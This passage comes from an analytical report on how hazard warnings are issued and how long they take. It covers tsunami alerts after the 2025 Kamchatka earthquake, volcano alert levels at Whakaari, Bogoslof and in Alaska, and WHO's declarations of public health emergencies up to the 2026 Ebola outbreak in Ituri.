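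Forecasts of wave height were more sensitive to these errors. *NWPTAC Responses to the Earthquake originated 29 July 2025* (Nishimae, 2025) lists successive forecasts from JMA's advisory centre for the north-west Pacific. The forecast for Severo-Kurilsk, a Russian port south of Kamchatka, rose from 0.3 to 1 m after 20 minutes to 1 to 3 m after 84 minutes and 5 to 10 m after 114 minutes. By the last forecast, waves had been reaching the southern tip of Kamchatka for over an hour. According to *A unified oceanic commitment to tsunami preparedness*, from the UN disaster agency UNDRR, waves of up to 5 m flooded the port, but nobody there died; sirens had sounded within minutes and 2,700 residents had moved to higher ground.

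Chebrov attributes the lack of deaths partly to luck. The earthquake began opposite the best-monitored stretch of Russia's Far East coast, during working hours, when scientists were on hand to advise. Near the regional capital, the waves were unusually low at a popular tourist beach that has no warning system. He adds that weaknesses in the public warning system could have led to many deaths in a stronger earthquake.

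The Pacific centre's messages reached other countries in about four minutes on average, according to the 30 of 46 countries in the Pacific warning system that answered the Intergovernmental Oceanographic Commission's survey. Indonesia's first message took 27 minutes to arrive. About half the countries acted before any message from the centre arrived, often because they had their own seismic data. Of the 26 countries that reported how long they took to respond after receiving the messages, 16 acted within half an hour.

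Kiribati, Vanuatu and Fiji reported taking more than 12 hours. Their clocks run 11 to 14 hours ahead of the universal time used in the messages, so some of these figures may be time-zone errors. Fiji's 754 minutes, for example, would become 34 if someone had confused local time with universal time.

### Getting the alert to the right people

The Washington State Tsunami Program's analysis covers what happens after a US centre sends an alert. It uses accounts from the tsunami programmes of ten states and territories, which know their own systems well but have a reason to stress their need for funding.

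A fast decision to issue a warning does not guarantee that the public will hear it quickly. In American Samoa, someone has to go to each siren to switch it on, which delayed the public alert by several minutes in a recent drill. Guam and Alaska have no duty officers on site around the clock. In Guam and the Northern Mariana Islands, national tsunami warnings cannot reach mobile phones through the federal alert system because the foreign-owned phone companies are not part of it.

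Elsewhere, phone alerts reach too many people because the centres' older software sends them to whole counties, including areas far from the sea. During the northern California tsunami warning in December 2024, millions of people who were not at risk received a message telling them to seek higher ground. This caused widespread confusion, unnecessary evacuation and car crashes. The state programmes want alert areas that match their flood maps, and fear that repeated unnecessary alerts will make people take warnings less seriously.

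Washington has about 3,000 miles of shoreline at risk but only one alert zone, so the centre cannot give the open Pacific coast and the sheltered waters around Seattle different alert levels. *The Kamchatka tsunami from a U.S. perspective* (Dengler, 2025) found that the public map for the 2025 event was also too broad. It placed every community around Humboldt Bay in the hazard area, even though California's own map for a worst-case tsunami marks some of that land as safe.

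Provisional wording can also confuse people. In 2025 the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center told Guam that it was still evaluating the threat and gave the earliest time waves could arrive, about five hours later. This was accurate, but local officials had to work out what to do in the meantime. The 2026 analysis recommends clarifying or dropping such phrases.

Even a well-aimed alert causes disruption and can put people in danger. UNDRR's *Tsunami alert highlights worth of global early warning system* reports that Japan evacuated nearly 25,000 people in 2025, and that its highest waves had reached 1.3 m by the time of publication. Nation Thailand's *Tsunamis observed in Japan after Kamchatka Quake* reports that one woman died when her car fell from a cliff, shortly after she suggested that her family evacuate.

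### How much error the criteria can absorb

Preset criteria are robust to errors in the first magnitude estimate because they depend only on whether it passes a threshold. If the estimate is 1.3 units too low, as in 2004, any earthquake of magnitude 9.2 or more will still pass a threshold of 7.9. With the same error, a magnitude 8.5 earthquake would be estimated at 7.2, which would not have triggered a regional warning under the Pacific centre's older rules but would pass the later threshold of 7.1. Russia's first estimate in 2025 would have fallen just short of 7.1, although it used a different magnitude scale.

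Lower thresholds catch more underestimated earthquakes but also cause more false alarms. It is hard to tell how many more from the published counts. The United States' 2025 national report counts nine earthquakes since September 2023 for which the Pacific centre sent international threat messages, but it does not separate those that produced a tsunami from those that only might have produced one.

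Warning centres cannot use an earthquake threshold to detect a tsunami from a volcano or landslide that barely shakes the ground. They need instruments in the water, which are hard to keep working. In 2011 the National Research Council found that DART stations failed after a little over a year on average, though they were designed to last four. The 2026 analysis still describes buoys going offline for months. NOAA is now deploying a DART model that can sit closer to earthquake zones and detect a tsunami within tens of minutes.

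Japan has gone further by laying cables with pressure sensors across the seafloor. These can shorten the wait for direct evidence to about a minute, but the first forecast is still provisional. In a simulated earthquake that Sumy and colleagues describe, one such network's forecast of the wave height at a point on the coast rose from 1.9 m after 70 seconds to 4 m after three minutes and 7.4 m after 13 minutes.

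## How volcano observatories set alert levels

Volcano observatories publish an alert level on a graded scale of danger and raise it as a volcano becomes more restless. A tsunami warning follows a single earthquake, but a volcano may shake, swell and leak gas for months before it erupts or goes quiet. An observatory therefore often has to acknowledge a danger before anyone can know whether the volcano will erupt.

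A volcano can cross two thresholds, the start of unrest and the start of an eruption. Researchers mostly check the timing of alerts against the start of the eruption, because it is easier to date than the start of unrest. An alert before the eruption gives people lead time, but if the alert comes after the eruption starts, the observatory had a recognition lag.

### From instrument readings to a level

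Rising magma breaks rock, pushes up the ground and releases gas. *Alaska Volcano Observatory Alert and Forecasting Timeliness* (Cameron, Prejean and colleagues, 2018), a paper mostly by observatory staff, describes how the observatory watches for these signs. Seismometers record changes in the number, size and frequency of earthquakes. GPS stations and satellite radar measure swelling, other satellites detect hot ground, and microphones for very low sound (infrasound) pick up explosions. The observatory counts a volcano as monitored only if at least four seismometers are working there and have run long enough to show its normal activity.

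The Alaska Volcano Observatory has no formula that converts these readings into a level. Its duty staff are a seismologist, a satellite specialist and a scientist who combines their findings. Staff usually discuss a change as a group before the scientist in charge decides. When an eruption is imminent or under way, duty staff can issue warnings themselves, which shortens the decision lag. They telephone the aviation authority and other agencies before publishing a written notice.

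The measurements used to set alert levels often conflict. On 18 November 2019 New Zealand's geological institute, GNS Science, raised the alert level of the volcanic island Whakaari (White Island) from 1 to 2. To explain the change, its bulletin *Whakaari/White Island* (Rosenberg, 2019) cited an increase in sulphur dioxide coming from the magma and a rise in tremor (continuous shaking) from weak to moderate. But earthquake numbers, ground deformation and water chemistry had not changed significantly. Rosenberg added that changes like these are common and have several possible causes.

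### Why most levels describe the present

New Zealand's scale runs from 0 to 5. Levels 0 to 2 mean no unrest, minor unrest, and moderate to heightened unrest, while levels 3 to 5 mean minor, moderate and major eruptions. Scientists can therefore use those top three levels only once an eruption has begun. GeoNet, the GNS Science programme that monitors the volcanoes, warns that an eruption may occur at any level.

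The Alaska Volcano Observatory devised its four-colour alert scale after a passenger jet flew into ash from Mount Redoubt in December 1989 and lost power in all four engines. From 1997, the definition of Yellow, the second level, included a forecast that an eruption was possible within the next few weeks. In 2007 the observatory adopted the international aviation colour code, whose definitions don't include time periods.

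Forecasting eruptions is hard partly because the same signs can appear whether or not an eruption follows. Cameron and colleagues counted 24 episodes at monitored Alaskan volcanoes in which unrest prompted an alert before any eruption, and only seven led to an eruption. Other volcanoes erupt with almost no notice. Okmok had a dense network of instruments in 2008, but they recorded less than two hours of clear warning earthquakes before it erupted.

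Descriptive alert levels leave evacuation decisions to officials. According to *Volcano alert level systems* (Fearnley and Beaven, 2018), the American and New Zealand levels contain no advice on what to do, while Japan's specify danger areas and the extent of evacuation, and Montserrat's determine who may enter which part of the island.

The volcanologist Paolo Papale proposed replacing alert levels with probabilities and leaving officials to weigh them. The trial of Italian scientists after the L'Aquila earthquake had made this division of roles more contentious. Fearnley and Beaven doubt that the roles separate so neatly. From 93 interviews with staff and users of the five US observatories, they conclude that levels raise awareness but that people need to talk with scientists to understand the uncertainty and decide what to do. Papale's proposal would still provide a value for *p* in the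 cost-loss rule, which levels do not. An observatory can also publish both levels and probabilities, as GNS Science did at Whakaari in December 2019.

### How often the alert came first

Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) carried out the widest check on alert levels in *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*. From 291 eruptions between 1990 and 2013, they selected the 194 with continuous alert-level records, at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries. They traced the alert level from 30 days before each eruption until its end and sorted the results into five categories.

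| Category | What the observatory did | Eruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Missed | Never raised the level | 75 |
| Too late | First raised it after the eruption began | 76 |
| Premature | Raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 |
| Almost | Raised it before the eruption, but not to a high level | 28 |
| Timely | Raised it in steps to a high level before the eruption | 10 |

The figure of 19% comes from counting both "almost" and "timely" as accurate, which gives 38 of the 194 eruptions. This standard is generous, since raising the alert one level above normal could qualify.

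A sixth category covers alerts for unrest that subsided without an eruption. Winson and colleagues checked reports from these episodes and judged the alerts appropriate because the volcanoes had shown signs of unrest. Counting these alerts as successes gives a much higher figure of 55%.

The two figures also have different denominators, since the 19% is a share of eruptions and the 55% is a share of alerts. The 55% therefore leaves out all 75 eruptions for which no alert was ever issued. Dropping those eruptions alone would raise the success rate from 19% to 32%, and counting the alerts for unrest without eruption raises it to 55%. Including the missed eruptions lowers the 55% to about 38%. That figure is still incomplete, because nobody knows how many episodes of unrest subsided without an alert.

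If an alert level is meant to describe a volcano's current state, raising it for unrest that doesn't lead to an eruption is correct, though a hotel owner who closed for a month might consider it a false alarm. Winson and colleagues' main recommendation is that observatories raise levels more freely, and they point out that missed and late alerts outnumber premature ones by 151 to 5. But all five premature alerts were followed by eruptions. The study's percentages imply about 59 more alerts with no eruption within 30 days, which would also have disrupted people who took precautions. If these are counted with the premature alerts, missed and late alerts are still more common, by 151 to about 64.

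Eruptions were more likely to have an accurate alert at volcanoes with more monitoring equipment. At volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers, 14% of eruptions had an accurate alert, compared with 43% at volcanoes with three or four, which usually also had GPS and gas measurements. Winson and colleagues could not find out when observatories had installed the equipment, so they used the most recent records. Some volcanoes may have received their instruments only after the eruptions in the study.

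Alert levels also depend on the judgment of the people who set them. In 2013, Indonesian scientists kept Sinabung below the highest level even as ash columns rose 7 to 10 km, because few people were at risk. They waited to raise it until a lava dome was likely to collapse and the danger justified an evacuation. A study that compares alert levels with eruptions would count that restraint as a mistake.

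### What Alaska's record adds

Cameron and colleagues avoided the problem with equipment dates by recording whether each volcano had a working seismic network when it erupted. They reviewed 53 eruptions at 20 Alaskan volcanoes between 1989 and 2017, and counted a success if the observatory issued any formal warning before the eruption began. The observatory warned of nine eruptions beforehand, reported another 34 during or after the eruption, and issued no notice at the time for the remaining ten.

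| Time since the previous eruption began | With a local seismic network | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| More than 15 years | 4 of 5 forecast | 1 of 7 forecast |
| Less than 15 years | 3 of 16 forecast | 1 of 25 forecast |
| **All eruptions** | **7 of 21 (33%)** | **2 of 32 (6%)** |

Instruments, the type of volcano and the size of the eruption all affected whether the observatory issued a forecast. After a long quiet period, magma has to force its way through blocked passages, which causes earthquakes that a seismic network can detect. Volcanoes that erupt often tend to have open passages and runny magma, so they give fainter signs. Among monitored eruptions, the observatory forecast six of the ten larger ones and one of the 11 smaller ones.

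Cameron and colleagues report a 100% success rate for monitored volcanoes after long quiet periods, but this excludes the fifth eruption in that group, Kanaga in 2012. It was a steam-driven explosion, which can occur without fresh magma reaching the surface. The sample is small, and the warnings ranged from less than a day before Redoubt's 1989 eruption to 130 days before its next one in 2009.

Monitoring also shortened the delay when a forecast failed. In the older part of the record, the observatory issued its first written notice an average of six days after an eruption began at an unmonitored volcano and two days after one began at a monitored volcano, excluding one delay of 76 days. In the most recent ten years, the average at monitored volcanoes was about six hours. By then the observatory had added infrasound, lightning detection and better satellite data, and the review does not separate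 their effects.

### Eight days at Bogoslof

Bogoslof, a mostly submerged volcano in Alaska's Aleutian Islands, had no instruments of its own when it began erupting on 12 December 2016. The observatory learned of the eruption on 20 December, when a pilot reported it. Coombs, Wech and colleagues later found that the observatory had missed at least four explosions (*Short-Term Forecasting and Detection of Explosions During the 2016–2017 Eruption of Bogoslof*, 2018).

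Within an hour of learning about the eruption, staff set up an automatic alarm using infrasound sensors elsewhere in the region. Over the next two days they added alarms for lightning and for shaking at seismometers on neighbouring islands, the nearest about 50 km away. The volcano exploded about 70 times. When an explosion sent ash to 7.5 km or higher, the observatory telephoned other agencies an average of 15 minutes after it started and issued a written notice after an average of 30 minutes. It sometimes warned them beforehand, because earthquakes preceded 12 of the explosions in the first half of the eruption.

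Much of the improvement came from using data that distant instruments were already collecting, so the observatory shortened the delay without waiting to build a network on the island. Coombs and colleagues could date the missed explosions from the same data. Most of the eight days were reporting lag if an unread seismic trace counts as recorded evidence, but detection lag if someone has to notice the signal first.

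Staff also began publishing the first notice as soon as they knew an explosion had happened, often before they knew the height of the ash cloud, and sending the details later. Tsunami centres handle their first magnitude estimates in much the same way.

### Known dangers at Nevado del Ruiz and Whakaari

People can still be in the path of a danger that an observatory has recognised in time. Nevado del Ruiz, an ice-capped volcano in Colombia, had been restless for about a year when it erupted on the evening of 13 November 1985. A hazard map from the previous month had shown that mudflows could reach the town of Armero. The eruption melted part of the ice cap, and mud reached the town about two and a half hours later. Higher ground was within walking distance, but about 23,000 people died, most of them in Armero.

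Barry Voight's 1990 study of the 1985 Nevado del Ruiz disaster found that scientists had correctly foreseen the hazard but could not say when it would strike. The authorities were unwilling to evacuate early or risk a false alarm, so they left themselves only the last few hours to act. The fatal delay came after the general danger had been recognized. A higher alert level would have helped only if it had led someone to order an evacuation.

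At Whakaari in 2019, the alert level was public, but people disagreed about what it implied. GeoNet's *Whakaari/White Island* (2019), a bulletin of 3 December, kept the volcano at Level 2. It warned that eruptions might be more likely than normal, but stated that the current activity, confined to the far side of the crater lake, did not pose "a direct hazard to visitors". Te Ao Māori News' *White Island Tours pleads guilty in Whakaari eruption case* (2023) reports that, seven days before the eruption, GNS Science had restricted its own scientists from going within 590 metres of the vents. Critics questioned how it communicated this restriction to tour operators.

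The volcano erupted at 2.11 pm on 9 December with 47 people on the island, according to The Conversation's *Whakaari White Island court case will change the level of accepted risk*. Twenty-two died and 25 were injured. *Eruption occurred at White Island* (Kilgour, 2019), published at 2.45 pm, raised the alert level to 4, which was quick recognition of an eruption but too late for the people on the island.

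Three days later, GNS Science put the chance of another eruption within 24 hours at 50 to 60%. The Business Standard's *Why New Zealand's volcano alerts aren't forecasts* reports that GNS Science lowered the alert level to 2 the same day. Despite this forecast, the change was consistent with the scale because the eruption had stopped.

Tourism Ticker's *Inquest* reports that a former director of one operator, Volcanic Air, told the inquest in 2026 that the company had relied too heavily on alert levels. White Island Tours took the bulletin of 3 December as reassurance that its tours could continue. Both companies had been convicted over the disaster, so they had reason to emphasise the official advice. But three survivors testified that they had not understood the risks when they visited the island.

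GNS Science was also convicted. According to Te Ao Māori News, its guilty plea concerned its duty of care to its employees, so the conviction did not settle whether its public bulletins were adequate. A court-appointed expert told the inquest that tourists should not go to Whakaari at all, because steam-driven eruptions can come with little or no warning. If the expert is right, suspending tours only when the alert level rises cannot make them safe.

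### What a graded scale adds

If an observatory could only declare an alert or not, and required a 50% chance of eruption to declare one, it would have stayed silent through a typical episode of Alaskan unrest. A graded scale lets it acknowledge the unrest without predicting an eruption. People with different stakes can then respond at different levels. For example, an airline might plan another route at Yellow, while a town might wait for Orange before evacuating. This should shorten decision lag, because the first level commits the observatory to less. However, neither Winson and colleagues nor Cameron and colleagues tested graded scales against a yes-or-no declaration.

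Users still need to know how often each step leads to an eruption. Cameron and colleagues examined 31 occasions when the Alaska observatory first moved a monitored volcano from Green to Yellow. An eruption followed six times and was already under way eight times. The other 17 ended with no confirmed eruption. Excluding the eruptions already in progress, an eruption followed the move to Yellow about 26% of the time. Airlines and emergency managers can use this as a starting figure, though the rate differs greatly between volcanoes.

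People can't use an alert level to tell dangerous weeks from ordinary ones if it stays high for years. Mount Cleveland in Alaska has spent months or years at a time at Yellow or Orange, so almost any eruption there comes after an alert. Cameron and colleagues counted its 12 eruptions from 2005 to 2017 as one event so that they wouldn't inflate the success rate.

Missing data can have a similar effect. US observatories list a quiet volcano as "unassigned" instead of Green if it lacks adequate instruments. New Zealand has taken a different approach at Whakaari, which has been erupting on and off since May 2024. According to Eastern Bay App's *A new eruptive episode at Whakaari/White Island*, scientists cannot tell Level 1 from Level 2 without live data from the island, so they will keep it at Level 2 or higher until they have working instruments there again. This avoids treating missing data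 as a sign of safety, but the public can no longer tell from the level alone whether the volcano is restless or scientists lack the data to know.

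## How the World Health Organization declares an international emergency

Until September 2025, WHO had only one formal alarm for disease outbreaks, the public health emergency of international concern (PHEIC). Its Director-General either declared one or did not, whereas a volcano observatory can raise its alert in steps. The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement between 196 states, set the rules for a PHEIC. WHO's members rewrote the regulations in 2005, after the SARS outbreak. Unlike an observatory, WHO has few instruments of its own and depends mainly on governments to find and report outbreaks.

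### From a local clinic to the Director-General

Under the Regulations, national officials have 48 hours to assess an urgent report from a local clinic or district. They ask whether the event seriously affects public health, whether it is unusual or unexpected, whether it could well spread to other countries, and whether other countries might restrict travel or trade because of it. If at least two answers are yes, the government must notify WHO within 24 hours of the assessment, as *Global Public Health Security* explains. A single case of smallpox, SARS, wild polio or any new subtype of human influenza is enough to require notification.

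These deadlines do not shorten detection lag, because they start only when a report reaches national officials. The 24-hour deadline starts when officials finish their assessment, and applies only if they decide that the outbreak meets the criteria.

WHO can act on news reports, messages from doctors or information from other countries without waiting for the affected government to notify it. But it must ask that government to verify the information, and the government has 24 hours to send at least a first reply. If the government refuses WHO's help and the danger is serious enough, WHO may share the information with other countries.

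The Director-General then decides whether the event is a PHEIC. The event must be extraordinary, pose a risk to other countries through the international spread of disease, and potentially require a coordinated international response. None of these criteria includes a number, such as a count of cases or countries, so the Director-General has to make a judgement rather than compare a measurement with a threshold, as a tsunami centre can do with an earthquake's magnitude.

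Before deciding, the Director-General consults the affected country and usually an Emergency Committee, a group of outside experts chosen for each event. The committee advises on whether to declare a PHEIC and what countries should do, but the Director-General makes the decision. *Use of Revised International Health Regulations during Influenza A (H1N1) Epidemic, 2009* describes the first use of this procedure, when the Director-General convened a committee on swine flu and declared a PHEIC the same day.

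### The nine emergencies so far

The table covers every PHEIC up to December 2026. Most of the dates come from WHO's outbreak notices and committee statements. The last column gives the number of days from the earliest known case to when WHO learned of the event, from then to the first committee meeting, and from that meeting to the declaration.

| Emergency | Earliest known case | WHO learns of it | First committee meeting | Declaration | Days between the four dates |
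|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1N1 swine flu | 17 March 2009 | 12 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 26, 13, 0 |
| Polio | No start date | No single date | 28 April 2014 | 5 May 2014 | –, –, 7 |
| Ebola, West Africa | 26 December 2013 | 23 March 2014 | 6 August 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 87, 136, 2 |
| Birth defects linked to Zika | August 2015 | 30 October 2015 | 1 February 2016 | 1 February 2016 | 60 to 90, 94, 0 |
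| Ebola, Kivu | Late April 2018 | 1 August 2018 | 17 October 2018 | 17 July 2019 | About 90, 77, 273 |
| Covid-19 | 8 December 2019 | 31 December 2019 | 22 January 2020 | 30 January 2020 | 23, 22, 8 |
| Mpox, worldwide | Late April 2022 | 13 May 2022 | 23 June 2022 | 23 July 2022 | About 14, 41, 30 |
| Mpox, central Africa | September 2023 | No single date | 14 August 2024 | 14 August 2024 | About 11 months to the meeting, then 0 |
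| Ebola, Ituri | 24 April 2026 | 5 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 17 May 2026 | 11, 14, −2 |

Seven of the emergencies have a usable date for when WHO first learned of them. The time from that date to the declaration had a median of 71 days and ranged from 12 days in 2026 to 350 in Kivu, a region in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

Most of that time usually passed before any committee met, as it did for H1N1, Ebola in West Africa, Zika, Covid-19 and mpox in 2022. Arranging a meeting does not take long. *World Health Organization Perspective on Implementation of International Health Regulations* reports that the H1N1 committee met by teleconference within 48 hours of the decision to convene it. The long waits therefore came mainly from the Director-General's choice of when to ask for advice. Kivu was the only case where the committee's own reluctance took up most of the time.

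The earliest dates are the least certain. Researchers first dated the illness of the child believed to have started the West African Ebola epidemic to 2 December 2013, then to 26 December. For Covid-19, *How Is the World Responding to the Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* (Maffioli, 2020) gives 8 December 2019, but an early clinical study described a patient who fell ill on 1 December. Genetic evidence suggests that the mpox virus behind the 2022 outbreak had been spreading between people since about 2016. Polio is an ancient disease whose first case cannot be dated. *Public Health Emergency of International Concern (PHEIC) has Declared Twice in 2014* describes that year's polio declaration as a response to the disease's renewed spread across borders.

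The time from first case to declaration also overstates recognition lag, because a first case is not yet an international emergency. One sick child in a Guinean village, for example, did not meet the PHEIC criteria. Those criteria are so loosely worded that experts can disagree by months about when an event met them.

### Covid-19

On 30 December 2019 health officials in Wuhan, China, sent local hospitals an internal notice about a pneumonia of unknown cause. Copies leaked online within hours. The next day the officials published a statement describing 27 cases. WHO's office in China found the statement on the officials' website, and staff at WHO headquarters found a report from ProMED, an email service for outbreak news.

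WHO asked China to verify the reports on 1 January. The Regulations required an answer within one day, but Chinese officials replied on 3 January, with information on 44 patients. They announced on 9 January that the cause was a new coronavirus, and Chinese scientists published its genetic sequence on 11 January. Thailand confirmed the first case outside China on 13 January. On 20 January Chinese officials acknowledged that the virus was spreading between people.

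The Emergency Committee met on 22 and 23 January. It had 15 members, including Jee, according to *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* (Jee, 2020). They split almost evenly on whether to support a declaration. Those against it thought it was too early, because there were few cases abroad and limited information on how severe the disease was. In its statement, the committee complained of the "restrictive and binary nature" of the choice and asked WHO to consider an intermediate alert. WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, did not declare a PHEIC.

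A week later, people in several other countries had caught the virus without ever having been to China. The committee met again on 30 January and this time recommended a declaration, which Tedros made that day.

The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed the international response at the request of WHO's member states, judged in 2021 that the outbreak had probably met the criteria by 22 January. If so, the committee and Tedros were responsible for a lag of at least eight days. The lag would be 17 days if the threshold was crossed with the first exported case. The panel found the Regulations too cautious for a fast-moving respiratory virus. It wanted WHO to be able to publish information about outbreaks without a government's approval, and to declare emergencies as a precaution when the evidence was incomplete.

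A separate Review Committee, which examined how the Regulations had worked during the pandemic, was more inclined to keep them unchanged. It put more of the blame on governments that had not complied with them or built the public health systems they require. It also proposed a new kind of notice for events that need an urgent response but do not meet the PHEIC criteria.

WHO's main defence is that many governments did little even after it declared an emergency. In April 2020 Tedros argued that the world should have listened on 30 January, when there were fewer than 100 known cases outside China. The Independent Panel largely agreed, calling February 2020 a lost month in which too many countries waited to see what happened. Jee writes that the declaration was partly meant to make countries with weak health systems prepare. But the committee also advised against restricting travel or trade,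 so a government could have read the declaration as a reason to be vigilant rather than to act drastically.

On 11 March Tedros described Covid-19 as a pandemic. The word had no legal force, because the Regulations did not include it as a category of emergency. By then countries had reported about 118,000 cases, some 37,000 of them outside China. Reported cases outside China had doubled more than eight times in the 41 days since the PHEIC declaration, although wider testing explains part of the increase.

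Many governments imposed their strictest measures soon after the pandemic announcement. This is weak evidence that the word "pandemic" alarmed them more than the PHEIC had, because Italy had already locked down on 9 March and governments could see its hospitals filling up. If most governments were waiting for visible harm nearby, a PHEIC declaration on 22 January might have changed little.

### When committees hesitate

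In West Africa in 2014, WHO knew of a confirmed Ebola outbreak for more than four months before an Emergency Committee met. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses* argues that the epidemic met the legal conditions for an international emergency in March. This is plausible because Liberia had confirmed cases by the end of that month, so the disease had crossed a border. Counted from 31 March, the lag was 130 days. Reported cases rose from about 120 to 1,711 in that time and eventually exceeded 28,600.

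The same paper traces WHO's hesitation partly to 2009, when its response to H1N1 looked excessive because the pandemic was milder than feared. If so, the simple cost-loss rule leaves out one harm of a false alarm, which is that criticism of one declaration makes officials slower to issue the next. The order of events fits this explanation, but WHO had also been moving away from running outbreak responses itself, which could have slowed it anyway. Some officials also worried that a declaration would hurt the affected countries' economies.

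In the Kivu epidemic, by contrast, a committee met within three months but advised against a declaration in October 2018, April 2019 and June 2019. By June the disease had reached Uganda, and the committee called the outbreak extraordinary and acknowledged that it had spread internationally. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) reports that the committee still opposed a declaration because it thought formal recommendations would not improve the response.

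There was a case for not declaring an emergency. WHO staff and Congolese health workers were already responding and had an effective vaccine, and a declaration might have led neighbouring countries to close their borders. But under the criteria, the committee was meant to judge whether the event was an emergency, not whether declaring one would help. The committee had in effect recognised the danger and declined to certify it, so the 350 days between the outbreak's announcement and the PHEIC declaration greatly overstate how long WHO took to notice the danger or act on it.

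The committee changed its advice on 17 July 2019, three days after a case was confirmed in Goma, a city of about two million people on the Rwandan border. Goma is in the DRC, so this case was not further international spread, but the committee treated the city as a gateway to the rest of the world. It also hoped a declaration would draw more attention to the epidemic, though attention is not one of the three criteria.

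In 2022, the committee and the Director-General disagreed about mpox. At its first meeting, on 23 June, the committee noted that the virus was spreading in countries that had never had an outbreak, but also that few patients were in hospital. Most members advised against a declaration. When they met again on 21 July, nine were opposed and six in favour. Tedros declared a PHEIC two days later, the first time a Director-General had overruled a committee. Between the first meeting and the declaration, reported cases grew from 3,040 in 47 countries to more than 16,000 in 75.

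Both sides had a reasonable case. The mpox outbreak had spread widely and needed a coordinated response, but only five people had died of it outside the African countries where the disease was already common. A member could vote no because they thought "extraordinary" implied severe illness, or yes because they were concerned about the unusual spread.

Some researchers suspect that the speed of the response depends partly on who is at risk. In 2018, Steven Hoffman and Sarah Silverberg compared the responses to H1N1, Ebola and Zika and suggested that international bodies moved faster when American citizens were infected. Maffioli believes China's economic importance helps explain why the world responded faster to Covid-19 than to Ebola in West Africa. The pattern is suggestive, but H1N1 and Covid-19 also spread through the air and reached new countries much faster than Ebola, which could explain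 the faster responses. Nine emergencies are too few to separate these explanations.

### How consistently the criteria have been applied

Two studies looked for a consistent standard in the statements that committees publish after each meeting. Mullen and colleagues (2020) examined 66 statements, from H1N1 to the early days of Covid-19, and found that committees often did not explain which of the three criteria an event had met. *How have PHEIC determinations changed since the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2025) extended the analysis to 101 statements issued between April 2009 and November 2023. One researcher coded each statement, and the full team agreed on the themes.

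The 2025 study found that committees gave different weight to the same facts:

| Consideration | Where it supported a declaration | Where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Spread between people | Its absence was a reason not to declare MERS, a respiratory disease, an emergency | The committee recognised it in Covid-19 on 23 January 2020 but did not yet recommend a declaration |
| Gaps in knowledge | The Zika committee cited them as a reason to declare, and the H1N1 committee went ahead despite them | The Covid-19 committee initially wanted more information |
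| International spread | It was a stated reason for declaring Ebola in West Africa | The Kivu committee acknowledged it in June 2019 and still advised against a declaration |

Some of these contrasts are weaker grounds for criticism than they appear. MERS and Zika differ in many ways besides how well scientists understood them, and a committee can reasonably weigh one criterion against another. The statements are also public summaries, so they may leave out the arguments that persuaded members. There is stronger evidence that committees have explained their decisions poorly than that the decisions were wrong.

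Because WHO explains its decisions poorly, governments cannot predict when it will declare a PHEIC, and there is no published standard for holding a Director-General accountable for a delay.

Statements have since become more detailed, averaging 1,020 words before Covid-19 and 2,992 afterwards. The 2022 mpox committee was the first to discuss all three criteria explicitly and at length. It was also deeply divided, so clearer reasoning did not produce agreement or a faster decision. The study recommends a standard interpretation of the criteria, which might help more with both.

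### Ebola in 2026

The most recent PHEIC had the shortest delay between WHO first learning of the event and declaring an emergency, but the outbreak was already very large by then. WHO (2026) reports that it received an alert on 5 May about an unknown illness in Mongbwalu, a mining area in the DRC's Ituri province, where four health workers had died within four days. A response team investigated on 13 May, and two days later laboratory tests identified Bundibugyo virus, a rare cause of Ebola disease with no approved vaccine or treatment.

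Tedros declared a PHEIC early on 17 May, after consulting the health ministers of the DRC and Uganda. (WHO's outbreak notice gives the date as 16 May.) In remarks that WHO (2026) published three days later, he said he was the first Director-General to declare a PHEIC before convening a committee. WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that the committee met on 19 May and agreed with his decision. WHO was still asking both governments about their official notifications when it published the outbreak notice, so the missing paperwork did not delay the declaration.

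WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives separate reasons for each criterion. The event was extraordinary because of the 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths, the deaths of health workers, and signs that the true outbreak was much larger. Two infected travellers in Kampala, Uganda's capital, showed that the disease had spread internationally. Countries needed to coordinate to find out how far it had spread and to contain it.

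Nobody knows exactly when the outbreak began. The first known patient fell ill on 24 April, but the Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Update on Ebola Bundibugyo Outbreak* (2026) describes a group of people exposed to the virus on 27 March, apparently while handling a body. Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports an American estimate that the first case occurred around 1 April. Reuters' *Ebola likely circulating in Congo for 2 months* (2026) cites WHO's view that the outbreak probably started about two months before 20 May.

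| Assumed start | Until WHO's alert on 5 May | Until the PHEIC on 17 May |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 March | 46 days | 58 days |
| 27 March | 39 days | 51 days |
| 24 April | 11 days | 23 days |

WHO referred to a "four-week detection gap" between the first known patient's symptoms and laboratory confirmation, but the dates it gave are about three weeks apart.

Some of the delay came from using the wrong test. A laboratory in Ituri tested 20 samples with a standard Ebola kit, and all were negative. The kit detects the more common Zaire species but not Bundibugyo virus, so the negative results did not rule it out. *WHO: Ebola Outbreak Is a Deadly Regional Threat But Not a Global Pandemic Risk* (Anderson, 2026) reports that staff then had to send samples 1,700 km to Kinshasa, the only place in the country that could test for Bundibugyo. Fighting had also displaced more than 100,000 people in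 the province, and early symptoms looked like malaria or typhoid.

The US Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, said WHO had been "a little late" in identifying the outbreak. Tedros replied that countries are responsible for detection, and that WHO supports them but does not replace them. His reply describes the Regulations fairly, but it does not address the ten days between the alert and the public announcement. Think Global Health reports that WHO was waiting for confirmatory tests during that time. WHO would not have needed a laboratory to identify the virus before giving notice of an unexplained, deadly illness.

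The quick declaration could not make up for the late start. When the outbreak was announced, it already had more suspected cases than any previous Ebola outbreak had at that stage. In August, Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reported 5,021 confirmed cases, and Tedros said the epidemic had "a big head start". By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. Given the fighting and the lack of a vaccine, the outbreak might have grown as large even with earlier recognition.

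### The new "pandemic emergency"

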